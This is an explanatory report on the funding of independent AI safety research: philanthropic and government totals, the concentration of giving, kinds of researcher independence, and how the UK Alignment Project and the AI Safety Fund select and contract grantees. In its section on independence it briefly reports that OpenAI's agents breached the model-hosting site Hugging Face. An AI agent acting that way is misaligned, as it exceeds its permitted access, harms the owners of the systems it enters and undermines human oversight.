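# Who funds independent AI safety research: philanthropies, cloud providers, AI developers and governments

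## What is a public-private partnership in AI safety research?

An AI safety research programme can be called a public-private partnership when a public body and a private donor both fund it, though the term has a much narrower meaning elsewhere. AI safety research aims to find, measure and prevent harm from AI systems. It includes alignment, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes as building systems that serve human goals without unintended or harmful behaviour. AI companies do part of this research themselves. Universities, non-profit organisations and small firms do much of the rest, with money from foundations, cloud providers, governments and the AI companies. These funders often pay into the same programme.

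A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *California SB 53* (2025) defines the term as anyone who has trained or started to train a foundation model (a general model on which others can build products) with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the National Law Review's summary. A legal duty needs a fixed threshold, but the looser definition is more useful for questions of funding because it adjusts as the best models improve.

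The narrow meaning of "public-private partnership" comes from roads, schools and waterworks. The World Bank's *What is a PPP* defines it as a long-term contract under which a private party provides a public asset or service, carries significant risk and management responsibility, and is paid according to its performance. Most of these contracts run for 20 to 30 years. The definition excludes a contract to design and build a hospital without maintaining it, because the builder then has no long-term reason to build well. AI safety programmes meet almost none of these criteria. Donors to a research fund do not agree to run a public service and are not paid for performance.

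However, the World Bank acknowledges that there is no standard international definition, and people in research policy use a wider one. In *Strategic Public/Private Partnerships for Innovation*, Cervantes (2016), then a senior economist at the OECD, included agreements that bring several public and private parties together to speed up innovation beyond what a government laboratory or a firm could manage alone. Governments initiate most of these agreements. In one of his examples, Austria's Christian Doppler Research Association, the state and the companies usually pay half each. This is matched funding, in which a public body and a private donor each pay a share of one programme.

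The Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute runs with the backing of other governments, companies and foundations, is a partnership in this wider sense. The AI Safety Fund is not strictly a public-private partnership, because no government was among the partners. Four developers launched it together with philanthropies, as OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) records. A better term for it is a pooled fund, in which several donors contribute money and one body makes the grants. Who pays, and what the payer then controls, matters as much there as in a partnership that includes a government.

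### What each funder can supply

AI research needs money, people, computing and access to models, and a funder may supply any of these. Money pays salaries. Funders often provide computing as compute credits, a prepaid allowance for training or running models on a provider's machines. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that backs the Alignment Project, put Amazon Web Services' contribution at up to £5 million in credits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service. Funders may also provide mentors, reviewers and engineers whom a small team could not easily hire.

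| Funder | Money | Computing | Access to unreleased models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropies | Yes | Mostly by paying for it | No | Advisers and reviewers |
| Governments | Yes | Some | Only with a developer's cooperation | Staff scientists, where they have them |
| Cloud providers | Sometimes | Yes, often as credits | No, unless the provider also trains models, as Google does | Technical support |
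| Frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes, to their own models | Researchers and mentors |

Only frontier developers have something to offer in every column, but they need not offer all of it. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, for example, gives outside researchers a monthly stipend, computing support, mentoring from OpenAI staff and credits for the company's API (the interface through which outsiders send requests to a model), according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). It does not give them access to OpenAI's internal systems.

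Only a model's developer can provide access to it before release. A model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which the developer produces in training and keeps on machines it controls. Until release, nobody else has a copy and no public service runs the model, so a foundation cannot buy access elsewhere. A cloud provider whose machines hold the weights has no right to share a customer's property. A government can ask for access, or perhaps order it by law, but the developer still has to provide it. After release, anyone can query a closed model through the API on the developer's terms or download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. By then, though, it is too late for a safety test to affect the decision whether to release the model.

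Developers typically give external evaluators limited model access, technical information and time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). The same paper notes that outsiders with deep access could leak developers' proprietary information, though this is unlikely, and that supporting them takes up staff time. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that work that depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing is often difficult for independent researchers to explore.

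### Four kinds of independence

In the simplest sense, independent research is research by people who are not employed by a frontier developer. This definition is too coarse to be very useful, because these people can still depend on a developer in at least four ways.

A researcher is financially independent if her income does not depend on a party with a stake in the result. A professor on a university salary who tests a closed model through its API is financially independent, but she still depends on the developer for access, since it can close her account.

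Access independence means the party under study cannot withdraw the models, data or computing the research needs. For example, a researcher might live on a stipend from a developer and study a copy of its open-weight model on his university's computers. He has access independence but not financial independence.

Agenda independence means that the researcher, not the funder, chooses the question. An assessor inside a developer may be free to follow any lead but need the company's approval for every page of her report. She then has agenda independence without publication independence.

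Publication independence is the freedom to publish without approval from the funder or the party under study. A team that wins a grant for a topic on the funder's list may publish whatever it finds, even though it did not choose the question.

Real cases are mixed in the same way. Redwood Research, a non-profit, investigated the breach of the model-hosting site Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood relies on a $36 million grant from the philanthropy Coefficient Giving. So OpenAI does not pay Redwood's salaries. But an outsider can hardly reconstruct what a company's agents did without that company's records, which the grant cannot buy.

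*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure, which includes computing, data, funding and model access. It treats a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as the grant runs, but a provider's credits as only partly the evaluator's own, because the provider can take them back. The paper reviews documents from twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by the international network of AI Safety Institutes. In these cases, evaluators who had authority over the design but not the infrastructure were never more than partly independent. In one joint test, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows Kenya running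 a model.

The sample is small and contains only well-documented projects. Part of the result also seems to follow from the definitions, since Adan and colleagues count an evaluator as independent only if it can test a system harshly without risking its own access. Still, the Kenyan case illustrates the distinction clearly by showing that a group can write the questions and sign the report but be unable to repeat the test.

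### Why each party takes part

Governments enter these partnerships short of models and specialists. The UK AI Security Institute is unusually well placed, with more than 100 technical staff, but it recruits senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and relies on developers for the "priority access to top models" that it advertises. Governments also want people to use AI. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, called trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption and presented alignment research as the answer. This motive is respectable, but it gives governments a reason to prefer reassuring results.

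Developers want ideas they would not have had themselves. OpenAI argues that nobody knows which approaches to alignment will last, and that today's dominant methods may fail to scale. If they do, it says, the world will need outside work whose assumptions do not all come from one company's plans. OpenAI adds that large laboratories often have no advantage on conceptual and theoretical questions.

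Credibility is surely another reason, though OpenAI does not mention it. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a policy manager at a non-profit, discounted much of the evidence from AI companies because they have a business interest in making their models look robust. Outside results draw less of that suspicion, or none. Companies may also have promises to keep. The four companies behind the AI Safety Fund described it as an important part of fulfilling a pledge they had made at the White House to help third parties find and report weaknesses in their systems.

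Philanthropies look for valuable work that nobody else will pay for. Some have ties to the AI industry. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) lists donors to research on AI risk and related causes, including founders and investors whose own companies speed up AI development.

### The studied party helps to pay

The basic objection to these partnerships is that a company whose products may be dangerous is helping to pay the people who study the danger.

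*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains why industry funding is a concern even if everyone is honest. Technology companies hold the data that scientists need and are also a major source of their funding. Without bribing or censoring anyone, a company can fund researchers whose sincere views and methods happen to suit it, and then leave them alone. The money leads to publications and the publications to promotion, so after some years researchers with those views hold the better academic posts. The paper calls this industrial selection. If this is right, a company's promise not to interfere with the results doesn't remove its influence, because it has already shaped the research by choosing whom to fund.

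OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the fund. According to OpenAI, the money neither creates a new selection process nor influences the existing one, but allows the institute to support more of the proposals that experts had already vetted. This is a good answer to concerns about how projects were chosen in that round, but it does not address the subtler pressure to please a donor who might give again. The fund is also less separate from OpenAI than this answer suggests. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted at the launch that the fund's advisory board includes Zico Kolter, who also sits on OpenAI's board.

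The objection is stronger for some kinds of research than for others. A mathematician who works on learning theory is unlikely to find anything that reduces a developer's sales, but an evaluator who reports that a model is dangerous may prevent its launch. This is why proposals for outside assessors are much stricter than the rules for grants. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says third-party evaluation is valuable partly because it is free of commercial and contractual ties to developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, which is difficult to achieve because many experts in the field own shares in frontier developers.

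Turning down the companies' money would not be enough either. A researcher who does so gains financial independence but still has to ask the company for access to the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) therefore calls for written terms on both access and conflicts of interest for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer.

### From the 2015 grants to the shared funds

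The field's first formal call for proposals came from the Future of Life Institute, a young non-profit in Boston, and no frontier developer backed the call. The institute held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and Elon Musk afterwards gave it $10 million for research. It planned to spend about $6 million of this in a first round.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) read the first applications with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and now the head of Anthropic. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that it added $1,186,000 because good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. Musk's gift had to be paid out evenly over three years, so any project lasting only one or two years would have left part of the budget unspent. The extra money also solved this problem.

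The institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants. The teams studied, among other things, how AI systems might learn what people want by watching them, how systems could explain their decisions, and how to keep weapons under human control.

There were conflicts of interest even though no AI developer was among the donors. A conflict of interest is a secondary interest that could bias a judgment, whether or not it does. One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several of its staff. The Future of Life Institute was asking Open Philanthropy for money while telling it how good the proposals were, and Open Philanthropy found fewer very strong proposals than it had been led to expect. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this on its page about the grant.

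The main steps since then are these:

- January 2015: Musk gives $10 million, most of it for technical research, as CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, reported.
- July 2015: the Future of Life Institute announces awards of about $7 million, according to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*.
- October 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the AI Safety Fund, with over $10 million from themselves and philanthropies.
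- July 2025: the UK government launches the Alignment Project with over £15 million.
- February 2026: OpenAI and Microsoft join, and the fund reaches £27 million and names its first 60 projects, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* records.
- Later in 2026: the institute, which had promised a second round for the summer, closes applications and on its page *The Alignment Project* calls a similar programme that year unlikely.

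## How much money is there, and who provides it?

Philanthropies gave roughly half a billion dollars to AI safety in 2025, several times what governments spent, and they plan to give far more in 2026. Companies have promised a lot of computing power but little cash, and nobody has a good yearly total for their support. All of these figures are rough, and they cover more than research because most funders also count training programmes and policy work as AI safety.

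| Source of money | Estimate | Year | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $480 million to $570 million | 2025 | Sum of the main funders' giving, with and without one broader fund |
| Philanthropy | About $1.85 billion | 2026 | Sum of the same funders' plans and part-year totals |
| Government | $130 million to $150 million | 2025 | Budgets of two institutes, plus a yearly share of longer awards |
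| Industry | No reliable total | 2023 to 2026 | Announced gifts only |

### Philanthropic money

The best current tally is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grants platform Manifund last updated on 1 November. It covers 13 funders and draws on grants databases, announcements, job advertisements and some private communications.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
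| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million |
| Six smaller funders | $32 million | $93 million |

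The 2026 column is much less certain than the 2025 one. For Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, Manifund relies on a target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. In July, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) had instead doubled the six-month rise in Longview's published running total, which gives about $354 million. Both methods are reasonable, but their estimates, made a few months apart, differ by more than $150 million.

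In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving confirms the steep growth. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone. The $351 million is lower than Manifund's $409 million mainly because Manifund includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general.

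The foundation's spending on technical safety rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to $81.7 million in 2021, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of events and grants up to June 2026.

### How concentrated is it?

By Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving provided $409 million in 2025, about 72% of tracked philanthropic giving. With Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million, the share is still 69%.

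A lower estimate still in circulation, that the foundation has provided 30 to 40% of tracked funding and about $336 million since 2017, is out of date. Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site, traces the $336 million to a post on the forum LessWrong with data up to 2024, where it was about 12% of the foundation's giving to all causes. An automated check on the site could not confirm the number from the excerpt it had.

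The foundation's public grants database lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million from its main AI fund in 2025 and, by Manifund's latest count, 75 worth $240.6 million in 2026. Those two years come to about $565 million, and the database is incomplete. The $336 million figure was probably too low even for its own period, unless it was based on a very narrow definition of safety. The foundation's spending in 2017, 2021 and 2024 alone adds up to about $293 million, based on figures in *A genealogy of AI safety* and Coefficient Giving's post. The share is also wrong for 2025, when Coefficient Giving provided more than half of the total, even with government spending included.

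Most of this money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* puts other donors' contributions at over $200 million in 2025, but that figure covers every cause the foundation supports. Forbes India reports that such donors helped start its funds for lead exposure and economic growth, so they may account for little of its AI grants.

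The number of funders also overstates the field's diversity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's funding vehicle, recommended $63.13 million in its main 2026 round. Moskovitz provided $29.03 million of this and Tallinn the rest. Both men also donate to Lightcone Commons, a new pooled fund. Manifund's table lists these funds in separate rows, and separate evaluators choose their projects, but if Moskovitz changed his mind about funding this work, three of the rows would be affected at once.

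AI safety research lost a large donor in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had given the field $18.7 million in named grants between February and August that year, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*. Some recipients had to give money back after the collapse.

Coefficient Giving's share should fall to about 54% in 2026 if Manifund's forecasts hold. Much of the change comes from the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI. In the most optimistic scenario of one forecast, *AI safety philanthropic capital*, that foundation provides about 57% of the money, so the field could replace one dominant funder with another. Some newcomers have no such ties. Astralis, for example, pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees.

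### What governments spend

Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight* calls the UK AI Security Institute the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models.

| Public body | Budget | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year to 2029/30, before a further £120 million | AI testing, research and grants |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million a year | AI testing and standards |
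| ARIA (UK) | £184 million in 2025/26, rising to £400 million in 2029/30 | Many sciences; AI safety is a small part |
| Canada's public funding | $36.5 million in total up to June 2026 | AI safety |

The British figures come from the budget plans of the UK's science ministry, DSIT (2025). The institute's flat £60 million a year was meant "to maintain current operations", so inflation would have reduced its real value every year. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government pledged an additional £120 million for the institute, but doesn't give the period. The extra money would triple the planned annual budget if spent in one year, or raise it by half if spread over four.

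The American centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). In June a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

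ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, backs ambitious research in many fields, so its total budget is a poor guide to its spending on AI. *A genealogy of AI safety* attributes $74 million in safety grants to it. The Canadian figure comes from the same dataset, but it is a total over several years and gives little indication of what the Canadian institute can spend in a single year.

The British and American institutes together had about $98 million in 2025, at about $1.33 to the pound. The dataset also lists $20 million from the US National Science Foundation and $19.7 million from Australia. Spread evenly over three to five years, the awards from ARIA, Canada, Australia and the science foundation would add $30 million to $50 million a year, which gives the estimate of $130 million to $150 million. The three-to-five-year period is a guess, and the estimate leaves out the European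 Union, China and other countries.

*A genealogy of AI safety* also claims that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, which is doubtful, at least for recent years. The amounts it lists for the UK institute, ARIA, Canada, Australia and the US science foundation total about $309 million over all years, less than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 alone. The claim seems to result from the paper's method. To avoid double counting, the dataset omits donors' overall totals and includes only itemised grants, and governments announce their programmes in large, easily itemised sums.

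### What companies give

The announced cash gifts are small. The AI Safety Fund, which is partly philanthropic, is worth a little over $10 million and has named no new grantees since December 2025. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project adds $7.5 million. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, pledged $5 million for safety research in September 2026. Together, these come to about $23 million over three years, less than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025. The true total is higher because this figure excludes the developers' own fellowships and grant schemes.

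Companies have also pledged computing and model access. Nvidia has committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits and access for the UK's new biosecurity initiative, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). At face value, each pledge is many times larger than all the cash funding above combined.

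### Why the totals disagree

*A genealogy of AI safety* counts about $764 million in grants over the field's whole history. In August 2026, *Announcing Trace* introduced a rival database from Manifund with a total of $2.8 billion, which had grown to $3.5 billion by November. New giving explains some of the difference between the two sources, but a gap this large must also reflect differences in method.

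One difference is that Trace includes estimates for funders that publish little, while the smaller dataset includes only grants with a source. Trace's estimate for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a multi-donor fund, is $47 million over its lifetime, but itemised grants make up only 9% of that. Manifund (2026) describes such totals as best guesses and adds that AI assigned most of the labels that sort grants by cause, some of which may be wrong.

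The total also depends on what counts as safety. Fieldbuilding makes up $326.1 million of the $764 million, about 43%, so a strict count of research would be far lower. Macroscopic's expected $100 million covers all its interests, including animal welfare. Investors have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups. That money pays for some of the same work as grants, and whether to include it depends on whether the total is meant to measure research funding or donations.

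Counting pledges inflates the yearly figures further. By late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. AI grants are only part of that, and by November the foundation had not published a list of them. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is also a sum of commitments. It includes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. (Stan's figure of $36 million for Redwood is about half as large, perhaps because it covers one year.) The two organisations will be spending the 2026 money until 2028 or 2029. Pledges can also go unpaid. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have materialised.

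The list price of credits can differ from both their cost to the provider and their value to the researcher. Suppose a provider sells an hour of computing for $10 and spends $4 supplying it. A gift of $1 million in credits costs the provider at most $400,000 if the machines would otherwise stand idle, and less if the researcher does not use all the credits. If customers are queuing for the same machines, the gift costs $1 million in lost sales. The credits are worth their list price to the researcher only if she would have bought that much computing anyway. Press reports can blur the distinction between credits and money. The summary at the top of TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’* describes £200 million being invested in the British biosecurity laboratory, but the article describes £100 million of public money and a separate £200 million in credits.

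Nobody outside the AI developers knows how much they spend on safety internally. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power over four years, without specifying a dollar amount, and it disbanded the team in 2024. Even if developers published full accounts, it would be unclear what counts as safety spending. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research but is now a standard step in making a commercial product. A company that counts this training as safety can report a very large safety budget.

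Finally, Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, so a tally that includes both organisations' giving counts some of that money twice. Manifund thinks such overlaps do not change its overall picture, which is plausible while Coefficient Giving gives so much more than the other funders.

The overlap can matter more for a single recipient. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters of FAR.AI, a research non-profit. They include Coefficient Giving; the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which Coefficient Giving founded with $55 million in 2019; and the AI Safety Fund, which is a pooled fund. Adding what the five gave away to what their own donors gave them would produce a total far larger than what FAR.AI received.

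### The Alignment Project beside the data centres

The Alignment Project is a £27 million fund (about $36 million). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. That is roughly 20,000 times the size of the fund.

This comparison is useful only for showing that cost is no obstacle. The four companies could pay for ten more such funds, and the total would be smaller than the rounding error in their investment plans.

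The ratio between these sums is a bad measure of how much the world cares about safety. The $725 billion pays mostly for buildings, chips and other equipment, which also serve search engines, advertising and ordinary cloud customers. The £27 million comes from only one fund and goes to research projects, whose main cost is often staff, through grants that can run for more than a year. Replacing it with all the philanthropic money that Manifund expects for 2026 changes the ratio to about 1 to 390, though that total includes much besides research.

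The ratio also doesn't show how much safety research would be enough. Five mathematicians may be able to prove an important theorem without a data centre. Coefficient Giving, which has more money to give than anyone else in the field, says that its main constraint is staff time and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If that is right, a hundredfold increase in funding next year would produce much less than a hundred times as much research.

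## How does a jointly funded grant programme work?

In a jointly funded grant programme, several donors pay for the research, and one organisation usually issues the call for proposals, organises the review and supervises the projects. The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), works roughly this way. AISI has published its rules for applicants and a sample contract, so outsiders can see how most of the process works.

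The programme's funding is only partly pooled. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, projects with government money get a standard agreement, while other funders in the coalition may issue their own terms. Two researchers who applied in the same round could therefore have different funders and different rights.

### From call to shortlist

The institute invited proposals on two questions set out in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to prevent AI systems from endangering collective security even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try to. Applicants could also propose topics outside the institute's list of priorities if these were relevant to AI safety. Researchers thus had a fair amount of independence at this stage to choose their own projects within the field the institute had set.

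The UK AI Security Institute planned the first round as follows:

| Step | Planned date in 2025 | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Call opens | 30 July | The institute |
| Short application | By 10 September | Research team |
| Shortlist | 17 September | The institute's research sponsors |
| Full application | By 15 October | Research team, with a sponsor's help |
| Funding decision | 5 to 19 November | Assessment panel, then selection board |
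| Start of work | Within two weeks of signing the agreement | Research team |

Universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the full length of the grant, which ruled out most PhD students from leading a project. Researchers without a host could apply, and the institute would usually pair them with an organisation that could receive and manage the money. Companies could get venture capital instead of a grant, in exchange for a share of the company.

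UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited the first application to 500 words on the problem and proposed solution, 500 on the deliverables and 200 on the budget. After checks on the host's legal status and finances, the institute's research sponsors judged each proposal on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver, and it had to pass on all five. Actionability included considering what industry and regulators need. That is sensible for research meant to be used, but it also nudges applicants towards problems that companies already recognise.

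Most of the selection happened at the shortlisting stage, when sponsors read a 1,200-word form from each team. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, an overall success rate of at most 7.5%. About one application in eight reached the shortlist, but nearly 60% of the shortlisted teams got a grant.

The timetable gave the sponsors one week to judge the applications, which would have meant more than 110 a day. However, the institute set the dates before it knew how many applications would arrive, and the judging may have taken longer.

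### Who makes the final choice?

Each shortlisted team spent three or four weeks improving its proposal with a research sponsor, who could comment on the methods, risks and budget. UK AISI kept the sponsor off the panel that assessed the finished application to avoid "advocacy bias", since someone who has helped write a proposal tends to want it to win. The panel made recommendations, and a Selection Board Panel made the funding decisions. UK AISI's guidance describes what these bodies do but does not name their members.

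Under the 2025 guidance, each funder in the coalition may also review and score applications by its own criteria. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were already members, so a frontier developer and a cloud provider could both score proposals for safety research. The rule may have an innocent explanation, since a venture investor has to judge whether a company is worth investing in and a charity may face legal limits on what it can support. Neither the guidance nor the announcement of the awards says which funders used this option, or how much their scores counted relative to the panel's.

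The institute's researchers eliminated the most applications and its panels made the final selection, but how much input the donors had is unknown.

### What a grantee agrees to

A successful team receives a funding agreement, which it usually cannot negotiate. Under the sample agreement from DSIT, the institute's parent ministry, payment is monthly in arrears, so the host organisation spends its own money, reports its progress and then claims the costs back. A large university can easily wait a month or two for the money, but a small non-profit may struggle. The institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

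The agreement gives the ministry much more control over the work than the grantee has. The grantee may not change the funded activities without the ministry's consent, but the ministry may change their scope and the size of the grant with reasonable written notice. It can also forbid the grantee from accepting another donor's money for the same project. Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice. A researcher who realises halfway through that a different question matters more therefore has less freedom to pursue it than she had before the award.

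The ministry may also stop payment, and reclaim what it has already paid, if an employee of the grantee brings the ministry into disrepute. Read literally, this could cover a scientist who publicly attacks the government's AI policy. A cautious university lawyer would notice the clause, though it is probably boilerplate and there is no sign that the ministry has used it this way.

The programme provides computing as well as cash. Amazon Web Services supplies dedicated computing, and the UK AI Security Institute told applicants that it also had a substantial budget with other providers. Projects with special security needs could ask for their own hardware. The institute now also lists API credits as part of the support. This support matters little to a team trying to prove a theorem, but a team that has to train or query large models relies on the providers.

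### Can grantees publish freely?

Government-funded grantees seem free to publish independently. Under DSIT's sample agreement, they own their results and can charge publication costs to the grant. The clauses on intellectual property, confidentiality and publicity do not require them to submit papers for approval, but do require them to acknowledge DSIT's support and keep its confidential information secret.

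The government also receives a permanent, free licence to use and publish whatever the project produces. If a grantee finds something that would embarrass a future employer or donor, the ministry can publish it even if the grantee objects, as long as the ministry has the material.

It is less clear whether projects with other backers can publish freely. When applicants asked whether funders would have to approve their papers, the institute said that any restrictions would depend on the source of the money and the type of project. It expected the usual reporting rules for grants, and possibly further limits on commercial or sensitive information where venture capital was involved. It advised applicants to check before releasing results. This answer was reasonable before the projects existed, but it means that the programme as a whole does not guarantee publication independence, and a particular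 team's freedom to publish depends on who signed its agreement.

### OpenAI's $7.5 million

OpenAI joined when the first round was almost over. It announced its gift on 19 February 2026 (Business Today, 2026), five months after the application deadline. The government announced the first 60 awards within a day of OpenAI's announcement.

The money passes from donors to researchers through an intermediary, Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that also belongs to the coalition. Business Today says Renaissance administers the grant, while OpenAI says only that it supports the administration. Neither explains whether Renaissance pays researchers itself or hands the money to the institute. This matters because the publication terms may depend on which of the two signs the agreement.

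OpenAI's contribution of about £5.6 million is 21% of the £27 million fund and 47% of the £12 million that the coalition added in February. The mean grant across 60 projects is £450,000, near the middle of the advertised range of £50,000 to £1 million. At that average, OpenAI's money would pay for about 12 projects.

The true mean cash award per project may be lower. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) quotes a launch offer that included up to £5 million of computing. If the £27 million includes that amount, the mean is about £367,000 in cash. The institute also described the £27 million first as available and later as awarded, and a fund can award less than it has available.

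OpenAI says that its money does not influence the selection process, and the dates make this plausible. The original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects of average cost, and £27 million could pay for 60. If the reviewers had ranked the shortlist by the end of November, as planned, the extra money would have funded teams further down the list without changing the ranking.

This reasoning assumes that the reviewers finished their ranking before the new donors had any say in it, and that no donor picked favourites among the projects near the cut-off. OpenAI's assurance covers both points, but the institute has not published the ranking or the date on which the panel completed it, so outsiders have to take OpenAI's and the institute's word for it.

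The fund's subject matter also makes interference less tempting. The institute picked out three projects to illustrate the range of its awards, and none sets out to test a product that OpenAI sells. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what a system should remember and forget. Stanford researchers are testing a training method that should make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce. LawZero, a non-profit, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

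### The advisory board and its conflicts of interest

The UK government describes the Alignment Project as led by its advisory board. UK AISI describes a smaller role, in which the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus. Neither description includes a vote for the advisers on individual applications. They could still have a large influence, because anyone who helps write the list of priorities affects who applies.

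One of the seven advisers is Zico Kolter, the OpenAI board member, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He was already an adviser in 2025, before OpenAI gave anything, so the company's donation did not get him the seat. But he does have a conflict of interest, because he has duties to a company that develops frontier models while helping to decide which dangers of such models researchers should study.

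Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which won one of the 60 grants. LawZero may well have deserved its grant, since Bengio is among the best-known scientists in AI. A fund that excluded every organisation linked to an adviser would lose some of the strongest applicants in a small field. The advisory board also includes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, and Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. A board made up entirely of people with no stake in the field would probably know very little about it.

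This makes the rules for handling conflicts of interest important, but the published ones lack detail. The institute told applicants that it would consider conflicts from the first review, to keep the assessment fair. It did not explain what counts as a conflict or whether an adviser or reviewer with a conflict has to leave the room. The rules for grantees are more specific. Under DSIT's agreement, grantees may not engage in activities that conflict with their obligations under the grant, and they must have procedures for managing actual and perceived bias.

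In 2015, Open Philanthropy published its conflicts of interest over the Future of Life Institute's grants, so readers could judge for themselves. The institute may have handled Bengio's case just as carefully, but it compares poorly because it hasn't published how, which would take little effort.

### No second round in 2026

The institute has shelved the second round planned for summer 2026 without giving a reason, but it still expects to run other academic grant programmes.

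The fund may not return, which makes it hard for researchers to plan. The institute had told unsuccessful teams that they could revise their proposals and submit them in a later round, so some of the 740 or more it turned down were presumably waiting for one. The 60 successful teams face a different problem, because the institute recommended that projects last only 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months where it paid for them directly. A laboratory that hires a researcher for such a project soon has to find other money for her salary.

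The delay also affects the worry that researchers will soften their findings to please OpenAI. That pressure is strongest when researchers expect to apply to the same donor again. Without a second round, it is weaker within the Alignment Project, though OpenAI supports outside research through other schemes.

### The AI Safety Fund changes hands

The AI Safety Fund initially kept its donors more separate from the choice of projects. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists eight backers: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The four companies also founded the Forum, which is the developers' own association.

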